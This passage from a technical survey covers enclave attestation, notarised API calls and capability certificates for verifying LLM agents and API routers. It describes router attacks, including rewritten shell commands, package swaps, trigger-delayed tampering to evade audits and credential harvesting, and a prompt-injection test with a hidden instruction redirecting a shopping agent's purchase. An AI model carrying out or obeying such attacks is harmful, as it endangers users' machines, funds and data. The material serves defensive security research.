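3. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the website, extracts the data and produces an attestation that it did so correctly.
4. The contract receives the result, and other contracts can read it there.

The enclave has no network access of its own, so the relay carries all its traffic. The relay can delay or drop messages, but the encryption prevents it from changing a price unnoticed. Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, later acquired Town Crier.

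If a model provider's API replaces the website, the same design can attest that a certain prompt went to the provider and a certain answer came back. The provider doesn't have to change anything. Grigor and colleagues estimate the running cost at about the same as a direct connection, but they object that the proxy reads every prompt and API key in plain text.

That makes the enclave's secrecy essential, and they consider it harder to guarantee than correct execution. An attacker who can alter the proxy's code can make it leak data, but a side channel may leak data even when the code is intact. They conclude that enclave proxies are best for public data such as price feeds. A leak would do more harm to a developer who sends a secret trading strategy in every prompt.

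### Aegis

Many agents already send their prompts through an *LLM API router*, a service that gives customers one account and one address for many model providers. The router ends the customer's encrypted connection, reads the request, chooses a provider and opens a second connection. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) summarises a study of 428 routers by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues found malicious code injected into the models' tool calls, access to credentials they had planted, and one transfer out of a researcher's wallet.

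*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop four attacks by a router. The router can rewrite a shell command that the model sent, which is enough to take over a programmer's computer. It can replace the name of a software package with that of a malicious package with a similar name. It can wait for a certain keyword or number of requests before making such changes, so that an auditor's tests find nothing. It can also search the traffic for passwords.

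All four depend on the router's access to plaintext. Aegis, Xie and colleagues' system, gives this access only to a small program in an enclave. The rest of the router stays on the operator's ordinary server, where it checks accounts, chooses among them and sends bills.

#### No text before the check

Before first use, the client downloads the operator's published source code, reviews it (or has a coding agent do so), and rebuilds it. The client then checks that the build's measurement matches the published one and that the operator has entered the release in a public transparency log. If both checks pass, the client stores, or "pins", the measurement.

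After that, a small program on the client's own machine handles each connection:

1. The client program requests an attestation report, which must include a hash of the enclave's connection certificate, and runs the usual checks. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
2. The client program sends the request over the connection with that certificate.
3. The enclave asks the operator's server which provider to use. The server can answer only with a name, and the enclave looks up the address in a table inside its measured image.
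4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged, apart from swapping the account credentials and removing some headers. It returns the response unchanged as well.

Xie and colleagues put the check first because many alternatives let the client verify a signature only after the response has arrived, when a dishonest router has already read the prompt. A coding agent may also act on the first part of a streamed answer before the signature arrives at the end. Aegis's encrypted connection protects each part of the answer as it arrives.

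Without the table of addresses, the operator could name his own server as the provider, and the enclave would send him the plain text while working exactly as published.

#### What the proofs assume

Xie and colleagues express secrecy as a guessing game. The host chooses two requests, the client sends one of them at random, and the host has to guess which. His *advantage* is how far he can do better than a coin toss. They prove that

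Adv(secrecy) ≤ Adv(memory) + Adv(execution) + Adv(report) + Adv(client link) + Adv(provider link).

To win noticeably more than half the time, the host would have to read the enclave's memory, make its program misbehave, forge a report, or break one of the two encrypted connections. Other theorems state that the host can't alter a request or response without detection, pass off a truncated answer as complete, or send plain text to an address outside the table.

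The game includes only pairs of requests that look alike from outside. The host still sees each message's length and timing, the provider, the account and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Xie and colleagues cite work that reconstructed the text of streamed answers from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. A router's operator is better placed to do this than an eavesdropper, because he can collect training examples through his own accounts. Padding inside the enclave would hide the sizes, but Aegis doesn't have it yet.

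The theorems also assume that the program in the enclave forwards everything faithfully and leaks nothing. Tests and code review support this assumption, but a machine-checked proof remains future work. Xie and colleagues did run an automated checker on a model of the protocol. They removed six checks one at a time, and each removal broke at least one security property. For example, requests no longer stayed secret when the report omitted the connection's key.

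One gap is that Aegis ties its report to the connection in much the same way as the designs in which Sardar and colleagues found relay attacks. Xie and colleagues assume sound hardware and exclude side-channel and physical attacks from their model, so their proofs don't cover an attacker who has extracted the connection's private key.

#### Measurements and a test audit

All four attacks worked against an ordinary router and failed against Aegis. As with Proof-of-Guardrail, the designers ran these tests themselves. The results confirm that the enclave blocks access to the text, but they don't show how well the system would resist an outsider looking for bugs.

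Aegis adds little delay. A small request to a local stand-in for the provider took a median of 5.7 ms, compared with 3.7 ms for the same relay outside an enclave, so the enclave accounts for 2.0 ms. Opening a session takes another 12 ms. Large requests are slower, at 52 ms for one megabyte and 183 ms for four, because every byte has to cross the enclave's boundary encrypted. Xie and colleagues sent 100 requests to each of three real providers, and all 300 succeeded. The median times were between 0.9 and 1.2 seconds, nearly all spent waiting for the provider.

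The trusted relay has 851 lines of code. Xie and colleagues also applied a broader count to both systems, which gave 1,236 lines for Aegis and 10,434 for the nearest open-source enclave gateway. That gateway does more, including handling payments and issuing signed receipts that a client can check later.

To test whether clients could review such a small amount of code, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults and asked two commercial coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. This is encouraging, but the faults were isolated and the code was a minimal test version, while a malicious operator would hide a fault carefully. One of the two faults Codex missed was a mismatch in the destination's address, which is the kind of fault such an operator would want to plant.

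#### Protecting the agent or its users

Aegis protects the client from the router. In the fund's case, the client is the agent, and the agent's host also controls the client program. The host could switch the program off, use a different router or type an order himself without the depositor noticing. Aegis benefits her only if the client program and the agent both run inside an attested enclave, so that the agent's own measurement shows that the check takes place.

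Even then, she can't check an old answer, because the guarantee applies to the live connection and leaves no signed record. Xie and colleagues say a deployment could add receipts for this purpose.

### Evidence-bound gateway provenance

Aegis lets the operator choose among the approved providers and accounts. A client who pays for a particular route may want to control that choice, and to know afterwards what happened. Wang and Tian address this with a contract for each request:

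*C* = (*R*₀, *R*, *F*, *k*, *h*).

*R* lists the permitted routes, each with a provider, a model name, an account and a web address. *R*₀ lists the routes permitted for the first attempt. *F* specifies which failure permits a switch from one route to another, *k* is the maximum number of attempts, and *h* is the hash of the agreed price list.

The operator signs a policy in the same format. An attested program in the enclave permits only what both documents allow. Suppose the fund wants model A and accepts model B only if A times out:

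| What happened | Decision |
|---|---|
| A answered | Accept |
| A timed out, then B answered | Accept |
| B answered without an attempt at A | Reject |
| A failed with a permanent error, then B answered | Reject |
| A timed out, then B answered from an address outside the contract | Reject |

A simple list of approved models would allow the third and fourth cases. But the contract can't force the operator to deliver messages to A promptly. He carries the traffic, so he can delay them until A times out and B is allowed. The record will show the timeout but not who caused it. A client should therefore name a fallback model only if it would accept that model anyway.

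When the answer is complete, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the number of tokens, the charge and a hash of the full response. For *n*ᵢ input tokens, of which *n*꜀ came from the provider's cache, and *n*ₒ output tokens, the charge is

β = [λᵢ(*n*ᵢ − *n*꜀) + λ꜀*n*꜀ + λₒ*n*ₒ] / 1,000,000,

where each λ is a price per million tokens. With invented prices of $2 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $8 for output, a request with 1,200 input tokens (200 of them cached) and 300 output tokens costs $0.0045. The client repeats the calculation, so the operator can't charge for a more expensive model. The token counts come from the provider, and the client has to take the provider's word for them.

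Like Aegis, this system checks the enclave before it releases a request. The client can read a streamed answer as it arrives, but it should wait for the signed record before doing anything irreversible. The fund's agent could display its reasoning early and place the order only after the record passes verification.

Wang and Tian's program converts requests into each provider's format, while Aegis forwards the original bytes. Xie and colleagues object to conversion in general, because attestation then shows only that the converting code ran, not that the client's exact request reached the provider. Wang and Tian partly answer this by having the client repeat the conversion of the request and compare the hashes. The response hash covers what the enclave sent to the client, so the client relies on the enclave's code to convert the provider's answer correctly.

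The operator stores the signed records and can learn secrets from them, because they contain hashes of the request and response. An operator who knows that a prompt is one of two texts, and knows the other details that go into the hash, can hash both and see which matches. A short answer such as "buy" or "sell" would be especially easy to guess.

Wang and Tian measured an extra 0.442 ms per request at the 95th percentile and a peak of 10,650 requests a second, 78.9% of an ordinary gateway's peak. These figures come from a single Apple computer without an enclave, so comparing the 0.442 ms with Aegis's 5.7 ms would be misleading. On Nitro hardware, they completed 30 live requests, each with only one permitted route. They tested switching between models only with simulated providers, and the contract's main feature has not yet run on live traffic in an enclave.

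*AEX* (2026) also produces signed records of requests and answers, but it relies on a trusted issuer's signature. Xie and colleagues point out that this requires the model provider's cooperation. An enclave gateway works without any changes by the provider.

### How small the trusted programs are

The word "small" describes the part that a reviewer has to read afresh, and the enclave always contains more.

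| System | Code specific to the shim | Size | What else the verifier trusts in the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Guardrail, model proxy, attestation server | No line count published | Linux kernel, Node.js, Python and other libraries |
| Aegis | Relay and table of destinations | 851 lines | A shared enclave toolkit and base image |
| Wang and Tian's gateway | Contract checks, request conversion, credentials, billing and signing | No line count published | The system software beneath it |

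Of these shims, Aegis can most plausibly be called small. Xie and colleagues argue that the community needs to audit Aegis's toolkit and base image only once, since other projects use them too. That saves work, but a bug in either could still expose every prompt. Proof-of-Guardrail's task is harder because the private agent runs in the same enclave as the program meant to control it.

### What a shim cannot see

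A shim can record only the traffic that passes through it. The host of the trading agent can place an order by another route, and the order won't appear in the shim's records even if the shim works correctly. The depositor is safe only if the order needs something that only the shim can provide. For example, the fund's wallet could require a signature from a key inside the shim's enclave. A chatbot's user has to demand a report for every answer that matters and treat any answer without one as unproven.

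A shim also can't verify what runs behind a provider's API. Wang and Tian state that their system can't infer from the model name in a request which model the provider actually runs. *AEX* has the same limit, and its signed records also don't prove that an answer is true or that no hidden prompt exists. A hidden prompt is normal for a private agent, since the shim is there so that the prompt can stay hidden. But the prompt may tell the agent to recommend the developer's own token, and a filter for toxic language wouldn't block that recommendation.

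Checks on single answers also miss patterns across many of them. An agent could advise a thousand customers to buy the same obscure token in messages that are each polite, factually correct and properly signed. A host could also run the agent twenty times and forward only the answer he likes, and he would have a genuine report for it. A shim could number its answers to expose the missing ones, but it would have to keep the count across restarts, and Xie and colleagues warn that a host can restore an enclave's stored data to an older version. Aegis avoids that problem because it stores nothing between requests, but this also prevents it from numbering its answers.

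## Proving which model, tools and other agents are involved

Suppose the fund's agent runs a loop that loads model weights from a file, sends the model a prompt and passes the answer to a trading tool. The host replaces the file with weights trained to favour a token he owns. The loop's code hasn't changed, so its measurement stays the same and the depositor's check passes.

The same trick works with anything else the loop reads or calls. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that checks a company's compliance with financial rules. It uses another firm's model with the company's own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task. A second agent finds documents for it and queries a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. Prompts and stored memory also influence the answers, and no single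 party controls all of these components. Otsuka and colleagues add that two deployments of the same weights count as the same model even if they behave differently in context.

A simple remedy is to compare each part with an approved value. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) does this for the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt just before the agent runs, and refuses the request if anything differs. But it is a simulation in which one process both takes and checks the measurements. In a real deployment, the host could edit that process to always report a match, so the comparison has to run in code that the hardware has measured.

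### Weights that load after the measurement

Tinfoil, a company that runs language models in enclaves, has built a tool for this called Modelwrap. As Tinfoil (2026) explains in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, the launch measurement can cover weights indirectly even though they arrive from disk later:

1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a public repository, and packs it into a read-only disk image.
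2. It hashes the image in blocks of 4 kilobytes, then hashes groups of those hashes together until a single 32-byte root hash remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*.
3. The root hash goes into the startup settings of the Linux kernel, which the hardware measures.
4. Whenever the model server reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. If the result differs from the measured value, the server gets an error instead of the data.

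The measurement then shows that the machine can't load any other weights. For a public model, the depositor can run Modelwrap herself and compare root hashes. A signature on the model files would be weaker evidence, because a malicious host could alter the disk after the enclave checked it.

In Tinfoil's own tests, the tree added about 0.8% to the image's size, and preparing the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer than without the checks. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the checks stop and the model runs at full speed. From then on, the GPU's isolation has to protect the weights.

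### Loading a secret model

If the developer keeps the weights secret, the root hash shows the depositor only that today's model is the one she used last week, not that it is the strong model she was promised. To establish that, someone has to test the weights behind the hash, perhaps in an enclave that hides them from the tester, as Tinfoil (2026) proposes.

The model's owner has a different worry, which is that the host will copy the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) outlines a design, developed with Tinfoil, that releases the weights in stages:

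1. The owner encrypts and signs the weights and publishes them as a container image. Without the key, the image is useless to the host.
2. The enclave sends an attestation report to the owner, who checks the hardware and the software. The user checks the enclave too.
3. If the checks pass, the owner sends the decryption key to the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them, encrypted again, to a confidential GPU.

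Red Hat presented this as work under investigation, not a supported product. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which a key management service decrypts data only for an attested enclave. If the GPU can produce its own attestation reports, the service could also release the key directly to it, so the software on the CPU would handle only encrypted data.

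Releasing the key to a genuine enclave gives the owner more assurance than the user, because the owner could have encrypted a cheaper model. The user also needs the enclave's evidence to include a commitment to particular weights, such as Modelwrap's root hash.

For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on securing model weights. RAND's two highest security levels require enclaves that withstand physical attacks, keys that never leave the enclave, and audited code. After TEE.fail, today's Intel and AMD servers can't meet the first condition on their own. The scheme also protects the weights only while the model is running, so a thief could still steal them from a badly secured backup.

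### Omega

A depositor who has checked the model still needs evidence about the adapter, the prompts and any other agents involved. The obvious approach is to give each agent its own confidential VM and collect a report from every one. Bodea and colleagues argue that this is too slow and too coarse:

- A confidential VM took about 18 seconds to start on their server, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 of them per machine.
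- Each VM has its own operating system, which uses memory even when the agent is idle.
- The standard report covers the VM image as a whole, so a verifier can't see which model or adapter a particular answer used.

Bodea and colleagues also simulated 10,000 agents on 64 machines, using about a million requests patterned on 12 hours of real traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. With one confidential VM per agent, half the requests took more than 1.8 seconds to start, twice as long as with ordinary containers, and one in a hundred took more than 38 seconds, 22.5 times as long. But the traffic data did not identify agents, so they assigned requests to agents at random. In practice, a few popular agents probably get most of the requests and stay loaded, which would shorten the delays.

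Omega, their own system, puts many agents into one confidential VM. It separates them with a feature of AMD SEV-SNP that divides a VM into privilege levels:

| Level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | A trusted monitor, which measures the software as it loads and controls what the lower levels can access |
| 1 | The platform that manages memory, storage and the GPU, and an orchestrator that starts agents and checks their actions |
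| 2 | The agents and the model server, each in its own sandbox |

An agent has no direct access to the network or the disk. It has to send a request to the orchestrator to call a tool or another agent, and the orchestrator checks the request against a written policy. One policy in the paper allows a coordinating agent only to use a market-data tool and contact one particular analyst agent. The orchestrator records requests and decisions in a tamper-evident log and returns the relevant part of the log with each result.

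The model server keeps the weights and adapters in its own memory, where agents can query the model but not copy it. Omega encrypts the memory an agent keeps between tasks and numbers the entries with a counter that only goes up, so the host can't restore an older version without detection.

#### Differential attestation

Hashing a large model takes seconds, and a new hash for every request would make the system unusable. Omega therefore measures the parts that stay the same once and adds only what is new:

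1. When the VM starts, the hardware measures the monitor. Omega then measures the firmware and the platform as they load, and stops if they differ from the expected values. The platform also attests the GPU.
2. The depositor's program sends a random number. The hardware signs a report that covers this number, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a public key created for her. Her program checks everything, and the two sides agree on an encryption key. They do this only once.
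3. She sends a request, a policy and a new random number, encrypted with that key. On the application's first run, Omega fetches the agent's code, model, adapter and policy from a registry, hashes each of them, and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
4. When the agent has finished, Omega hashes her request, her policy and the result. It combines these with the stored hashes and her random number in a new report.

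| What Omega attests | How often | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, including the GPU | Once per user | 8.3 s |
| The model | On first use | 15.6 s |
| The agent | On first use | 1.6 s |
| The request and result | Every time | About 0.2 s |

Attestation therefore takes almost 26 seconds for the first request and a fifth of a second for each later one. Because the report lists the parts separately, a depositor can also tell when the developer has changed only the adapter.

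Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, an automated tool for analysing security protocols. They proved that a user accepts a result only if a genuine copy of Omega computed it with the configuration specified in the request. They analysed the platform attestation and the agent's execution separately, and assumed that the underlying CPU and GPU attestation works.

The drawback to these savings is that every later report depends on the platform check at the start. If AMD revokes the chip's key on Thursday, a depositor who attested the platform on Monday won't notice until she repeats the check.

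Outside tools are a larger gap. Bodea and colleagues list "tool attestation" as their defence against malicious tools, but the protocol measures only the platform, GPU, agent code, models, adapters and user inputs. They don't explain how Omega would measure a tool on another company's server. For such a tool, the depositor gets a policy that names the permitted server and function, and a log of the calls. Grigor and colleagues handle outside parts by publishing a document that lists each part and how to verify it. The document's hash serves as the agent's identity.

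#### Measurements of the prototype

Bodea and colleagues built a prototype on an AMD server with an Nvidia H100, but it does not yet use the privilege levels that are supposed to keep the agents apart. They also ran their tests without the measured startup of step 1. They estimate that the isolation would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time, based on how long the processor takes to switch levels. This estimate of the delay is reasonable, but it does not show that the isolation would stop an attack.

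| Measure | Omega compared with one confidential VM per agent | Omega compared with ordinary containers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an agent | 181 times faster | 3.3 times slower |
| Time per step on web tasks | 5–20% shorter | 36% longer on average |
| Peak memory | About a tenth | 1.54 GiB more |
| Wait for the model's first word fragment | 31.3 ms instead of 31.8 ms | 31.3 ms instead of 20.4 ms |

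The web tasks came from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents work with copies of real websites. The times exclude calculating measurements. Agents in the same VM also exchanged messages through shared memory, up to 7.4 times faster than agents in separate confidential VMs. This is a good result, but it falls short of the more than tenfold improvement claimed in the paper's introduction.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies against planted instructions, such as a hidden note telling a shopping agent to buy two guitars instead of one. These attacks led the agent to make a harmful tool call 98% of the time without a policy and never with one. But the tools were mock-ups, and they wrote each policy with the attack in mind. Where the attack changed the amount of a payment, the policy required the user to confirm it.

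Even when the policy blocks the harmful call, the agent may not complete its task. The largest of three models made the right tool call 99% of the time without an attack, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack with the policy switched on. With the policy on, the smallest model made the right call under attack only 27% of the time.

Omega's agents share a VM, so a flaw in its Linux-based platform or Python orchestrator could expose all of them. Arca avoids this danger but has to start an enclave for each container.

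### AgenTEE

In Omega, the untrusted party is a cloud company. When an agent runs on a phone, the host may be the user. The companies that supply the agent and the model worry that the user will copy their products, and they may not trust each other either.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent, the model engine and each third-party application in its own *realm*, which is a confidential VM under Arm CCA. Each realm starts from a public image and connects to the company that owns the part it runs. The company checks the realm's attestation report and only then sends its secret material, such as the weights, the prompt or the agent's code. The realms attest to one another before they exchange data through memory that the phone's operating system can't read.

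This removes the phone's hypervisor, about 300,000 lines of code, from the trusted computing base. The base still includes Arm's realm manager, which has about 27,000 lines, and the software in each realm.

With no production hardware available, Abdollahi and colleagues used an inexpensive development board with prototype firmware. They tested a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small models, and compared AgenTEE with two ordinary processes on the same board. The times below are medians over nine queries:

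| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | AgenTEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.5 s | 98.3 s | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.8 s | 289.6 s | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.8 s | 170.8 s | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.3 s | 485.2 s | 4.9% |

(For the last row, Abdollahi and colleagues print 4.08%, but their own times give 4.9%.)

The increase is small, but eight minutes is too long to wait for a travel plan. A modern phone would be much faster, and future versions of Arm CCA should let realms use a GPU. If the model becomes much faster and communication between the realms doesn't, the percentage increase could rise. The tests covered only the agent and the model, so they don't show what third-party applications would add.

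AgenTEE protects secrets, such as model weights, better than it identifies them. The measurement covers the public image, and the model company sends the weights afterwards. The agent's developer can check that the model's realm started from the expected image, but must trust the model company about which weights it sent. Putting a root hash of the weights in the image, as in Modelwrap, would let the developer check them too.

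### Credentials that a new tool voids

An agent can also become more powerful without any change to its code. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets them discover new tools while they run. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) therefore argues that verifying an agent's hardware isn't enough, and calls for "capability attestation" as well.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that is tied to the agent's full set of tools. (This is a different Zhou from the one who worked on dstack.) The certificate names the model and contains a hash of the tool list:

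*H* = SHA-256(list of all tools, each with its version, code hash and permissions).

Before the agent can use a password or an API key, a verifier hashes the current list and grants access only if the result equals *H*. Suppose the fund's agent has a certificate for a price feed and a trading tool, and then installs an email tool from a marketplace. The hashes no longer match, so the agent loses access to the fund's trading account until an authorized person issues a new certificate. An ordinary access token would have remained valid.

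An agent can issue certificates to its own helpers, but it can't give them more access than it has. A basic check takes 97 microseconds, and one that hides the tool list from the verifier takes 13.8 milliseconds. Zhou, who designed the system, tried seven known attacks, including adding a tool and replacing one, on a group of five agents. The system detected all seven and raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks.

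The reliability of the check depends on who supplies the current list of tools. If the host controls the program that lists them, it can add a new tool and still submit the old list. The check is much stronger if it runs inside an enclave or in a proxy that every tool call has to pass through.

Although it is called "full", the hash also includes the code only of open-source tools. For closed-source tools, it includes just the public description (name, version and interface), so the company behind such a tool can rewrite its code without affecting the certificate. The hash deliberately excludes the agent's memory, because that changes with every conversation. Someone could therefore plant a false memory, such as that the depositors have approved larger trades, without affecting the certificate.

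The certificate identifies the model only by provider, name and version, which a dishonest host can copy. Zhou suggests rerunning recorded prompts on the declared model with the randomness setting at zero, then comparing the answers character by character. Repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 98.7% of characters, but those from Kimi K2.5 agreed on only 16.9%. Answers from different models agreed on 11.4% on average, so the comparison is good evidence for models like Claude Haiku 4.5 but almost useless for models like Kimi K2.5.

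Another way to check the claims is to test the agent before it gets its credentials. In *AgentDID* (2026), the issuer tests whether the agent uses the model it claims and can reach the tools it declares, then records its benchmark scores. This shows only what the agent could do at the time of the test, and a host could swap the model afterwards.

#### Agents that acquire tools as they run

Zhou's rule, applied strictly, stops an agent whenever it finds a new tool. That suits a trading agent with three tools that rarely change, but a general assistant that looks for a suitable tool for each task would spend much of its time waiting for approval.

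Zhou offers two ways to loosen the rule, but both weaken the requirement that somebody approve each change. A certificate can permit a category, such as any 2.x version of a web search tool, but then it doesn't pin the code of later versions in that category. Or it can expire quickly and renew automatically, but then the agent may use a new tool before anyone has looked at it. An agent with ten tools that change weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year. These take almost no computing time, so the main constraint is people's time to review changes.

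A tool that runs arbitrary code raises a harder problem, because the agent can use it to write whatever other tool it needs. The certificate correctly records that the agent can execute code, but its hash stays the same whether the agent calculates an average or writes a program that emails the customers' files to a stranger. Zhou proposes confining such a tool to a sandbox or monitoring it as it runs, and estimates that full monitoring would take at least as much computing power as the agent itself.

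## Agents that call outside model services

Omega and AgenTEE both need the model to run inside an enclave. Many agents can't do this because they reach Claude or GPT through a company's API, which returns text without an attestation report. The host runs only fairly light code that assembles a prompt, sends it, reads the answer and calls a tool. Grigor and colleagues see this code as the main target for a dishonest host. The host can edit the prompt on its way out or the answer on its way back without touching the model.

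The VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) framework assumes that the model company is honest and requires the host to prove what the company and the agent sent each other.

### Parts, traces and the Agent Identity Document

In VET, an agent 𝒜 is a pair (Core, 𝒯). Core is the language model, and 𝒯 is the set of tools it may use. Core reads the transcript *h* of everything so far and returns

(*y*, *T*) = Core(*h*),

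where *y* is text and *T* is a set of tool calls. The agent's code makes these calls, adds the results to *h* and runs Core again. A run with several steps leaves an *execution trace*,

τ = ((*y*₀, *T*₀), (*y*₁, *T*₁), …, (*y*ₙ, *T*ₙ)),

in which each *T* also records what the tools returned.

Suppose the fund's agent asks a price feed for a token's price, gets $40, and then sends "sell 200" to its trading tool. The order is authentic if it appears in a valid trace from a real run, either as Core's text or as the input to a tool. Grigor and colleagues require a real run because someone who can choose the prompt can steer a language model to almost any text.

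The depositor can check a trace only if she knows what the agent's parts are and how to verify each one. The developer therefore publishes an *Agent Identity Document* (AID). An excerpt from VeriTrade's has these two entries:

| Part | Service | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Claude Haiku 4.5, dated version, at Anthropic's API | Web Proof, with the notary's public key and the protocol version |
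| Market sentiment tool | Polymarket's API | Proxy in an Intel TDX enclave, with the enclave's public key |

For a service that the agent verifies with Web Proofs, the entry should also include the hashes of two short programs. One turns the agent's text into a web request, and the other extracts the answer from the web response. Both always give the same output for the same input, so the depositor's software can rerun them and compare the results. This lets VET verify the agent's own lightweight code without putting it in an enclave.

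The agent's identifier is the document's hash, so switching to another model or notary changes the identifier, and the depositor has to decide again whether to trust the agent.

### The composition theorem

Each part of the agent has its own kind of proof, and each kind resists only certain attackers. Let Adv(Core) be the class of attackers that Core's proof resists, and Adv(*t*) the class that the proof for tool *t* resists. Grigor and colleagues show that if every part's proof system accepts all honest runs and rejects false ones, the combined system does the same against

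Adv(𝒜) = Adv(Core) ∩ ⋂ₜ Adv(*t*), for all tools *t* in 𝒯.

The sign ∩ means that the combined proof resists only attackers who belong to every one of the classes. VeriTrade's Core proof resists hosts who can't get the notary to sign a false session, and its market-data proofs resist hosts who can't break an Intel enclave. A host who has extracted an Intel key, as in the TEE.fail attack, can forge a price of $400 for the $40 token. Claude then reacts to the false price, and the honest notary correctly certifies Claude's answer. The combined proof fails against this host even though Core's proof is sound. Adding a tool can therefore never make the combined proof resist more attackers, and may well make it resist fewer.

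The theorem holds because the verifier checks every partial proof and checks that they fit together, so that the price in Claude's prompt is the one the proxy certified. If she accepts an order that no valid run produced, at least one partial proof must be false, which contradicts the assumption about that part. If the trace contains *n* partial proofs and the host can forge each with probability at most ε, he can forge at least one with probability at most *n*ε, which stays negligible for a trace of limited length.

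Without the check that the parts fit together, the host could combine a genuine price from this morning with Claude's genuine answer to a different prompt.

### A Web Proof step by step

A saved copy of the agent's conversation with Anthropic proves nothing to the depositor, because the host holds the same TLS keys as Anthropic and could have written the answers himself. A Web Proof solves this by involving a notary while the connection is open. Grigor and colleagues use TLSNotary, an open-source protocol from a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation. As TLSNotary's *Introduction* and the VET paper describe it, a call to Claude goes like this:

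1. The host's program connects to Anthropic, and the notary takes part in the handshake through *multi-party computation* (MPC), a technique that lets two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Each ends up with a share of the session keys, and neither has a whole key.
2. Together they encrypt and authenticate the request. The notary doesn't see the text, and Anthropic receives what looks like an ordinary request.
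3. Anthropic's answer arrives. The host can't replace it with one of his own, because he would need the full key to authenticate the replacement.
4. The notary signs *commitments* to the request, the response and the server's identity. A commitment resembles a hash in that it fixes the data without revealing them.
5. The host gives the depositor the signed commitments and the parts of the conversation that he wants to reveal. Zero-knowledge proofs show that these parts match the commitments.
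6. The depositor's software checks the notary's signature and the server's certificate, then runs the two short programs from the AID.

#### Hiding the access key and the prompt

The request includes the host's access key for Claude. The joint encryption hides the key from the notary, and the host blanks it out before showing the request to anyone else. According to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the notary sees only the time of the session, the length of the messages, the number of round trips and the type of encryption. It doesn't learn which server the host is talking to.

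Grigor and colleagues also want to hide proprietary prompts, which is harder to reconcile with verification. If the host blanks out the prompt, the depositor can't rerun the program that built it. The host may have added a line that favours his own token, and the notary's signature would still be valid. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the hidden request follows the published template, and according to TLSNotary, other proof software can use its commitments for such purposes. Grigor and colleagues mention stronger proofs over whole traces but don't develop them.

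#### What trust in the notary means

If the depositor acts as the notary herself, she doesn't have to trust anyone else to witness the session. But she has to be online for every call, and her evidence won't convince an auditor, since she and the host could have invented the session together. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that in every current protocol of this kind, people who were not in the session rely on the signature of someone who was.

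A notary who colludes with the host, or a thief who steals the notary's signing key, can therefore sign a conversation that never took place. The fund's host can't be his own notary. Grigor and colleagues call trust in a notary a strictly weaker assumption than trust in an enclave. This is true for secrecy, because a dishonest notary still can't read the prompt, but doubtful for authenticity, because a bribed notary can certify a false trade just as someone with a stolen Intel key can.

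One remedy is to require signatures from several independent notaries. This works well for a bank balance but probably less well for a language model, because each notary would presumably need its own session, and Claude may answer "buy" in one and "hold" in another. Grigor and colleagues also suggest splitting a single notary's role among several organisations, but the TLSNotary project said in June 2026 that this was not yet practical. Other projects make notaries deposit money that they lose if they cheat.

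TLSNotary is also unfinished. It supports TLS 1.2 but not TLS 1.3, so it would stop working with a model company's API if the company dropped TLS 1.2. In May 2026, the roadmap of PSE, the lab that develops TLSNotary, listed the TLS 1.3 work as paused and a production-ready release as due in the second half of the year.

#### Proxy mode

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster alternative that doesn't use MPC. The notary relays the encrypted traffic between the host and Anthropic and records it, but can't read it. The host later proves in zero knowledge that he knows the secret from which the session's keys were derived and that the recorded traffic matches those keys. He can't change Anthropic's answer because the notary already has the encrypted version.

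In this mode, however, the host holds the full session keys during the connection. If the host could also take over the network path between the notary and Anthropic, he could send the notary a forged answer. The notary also learns which server the agent uses, and the server sees the notary's network address and may block it. TLSNotary recommends MPC for high-stakes uses such as financial proofs, so a trading fund should probably use MPC even though it is slower.

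### What notarised calls cost in time

Grigor and colleagues measured the MPC version with models from several providers. The host and the notary ran on Google Cloud, with a latency of 5 milliseconds and a bandwidth of about 5 gigabits per second between them. Each test exchange had a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte response.

The first design kept one connection open for the whole conversation. Setup took 9.8 seconds for six messages, the most it could handle. The improved design opened a new connection for every message and prepared the next connection while the model was still answering. Initial setup fell to about 1.5 seconds, and conversations could run to 32 messages.

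The table gives average times per message in seconds, with the ratio to a direct call in brackets.

| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 (1.05×) | 3.30 (1.51×) | 7.30 (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 (1.09×) | 2.46 (1.37×) | 6.61 (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 (1.02×) | 5.34 (1.16×) | 8.86 (1.93×) |
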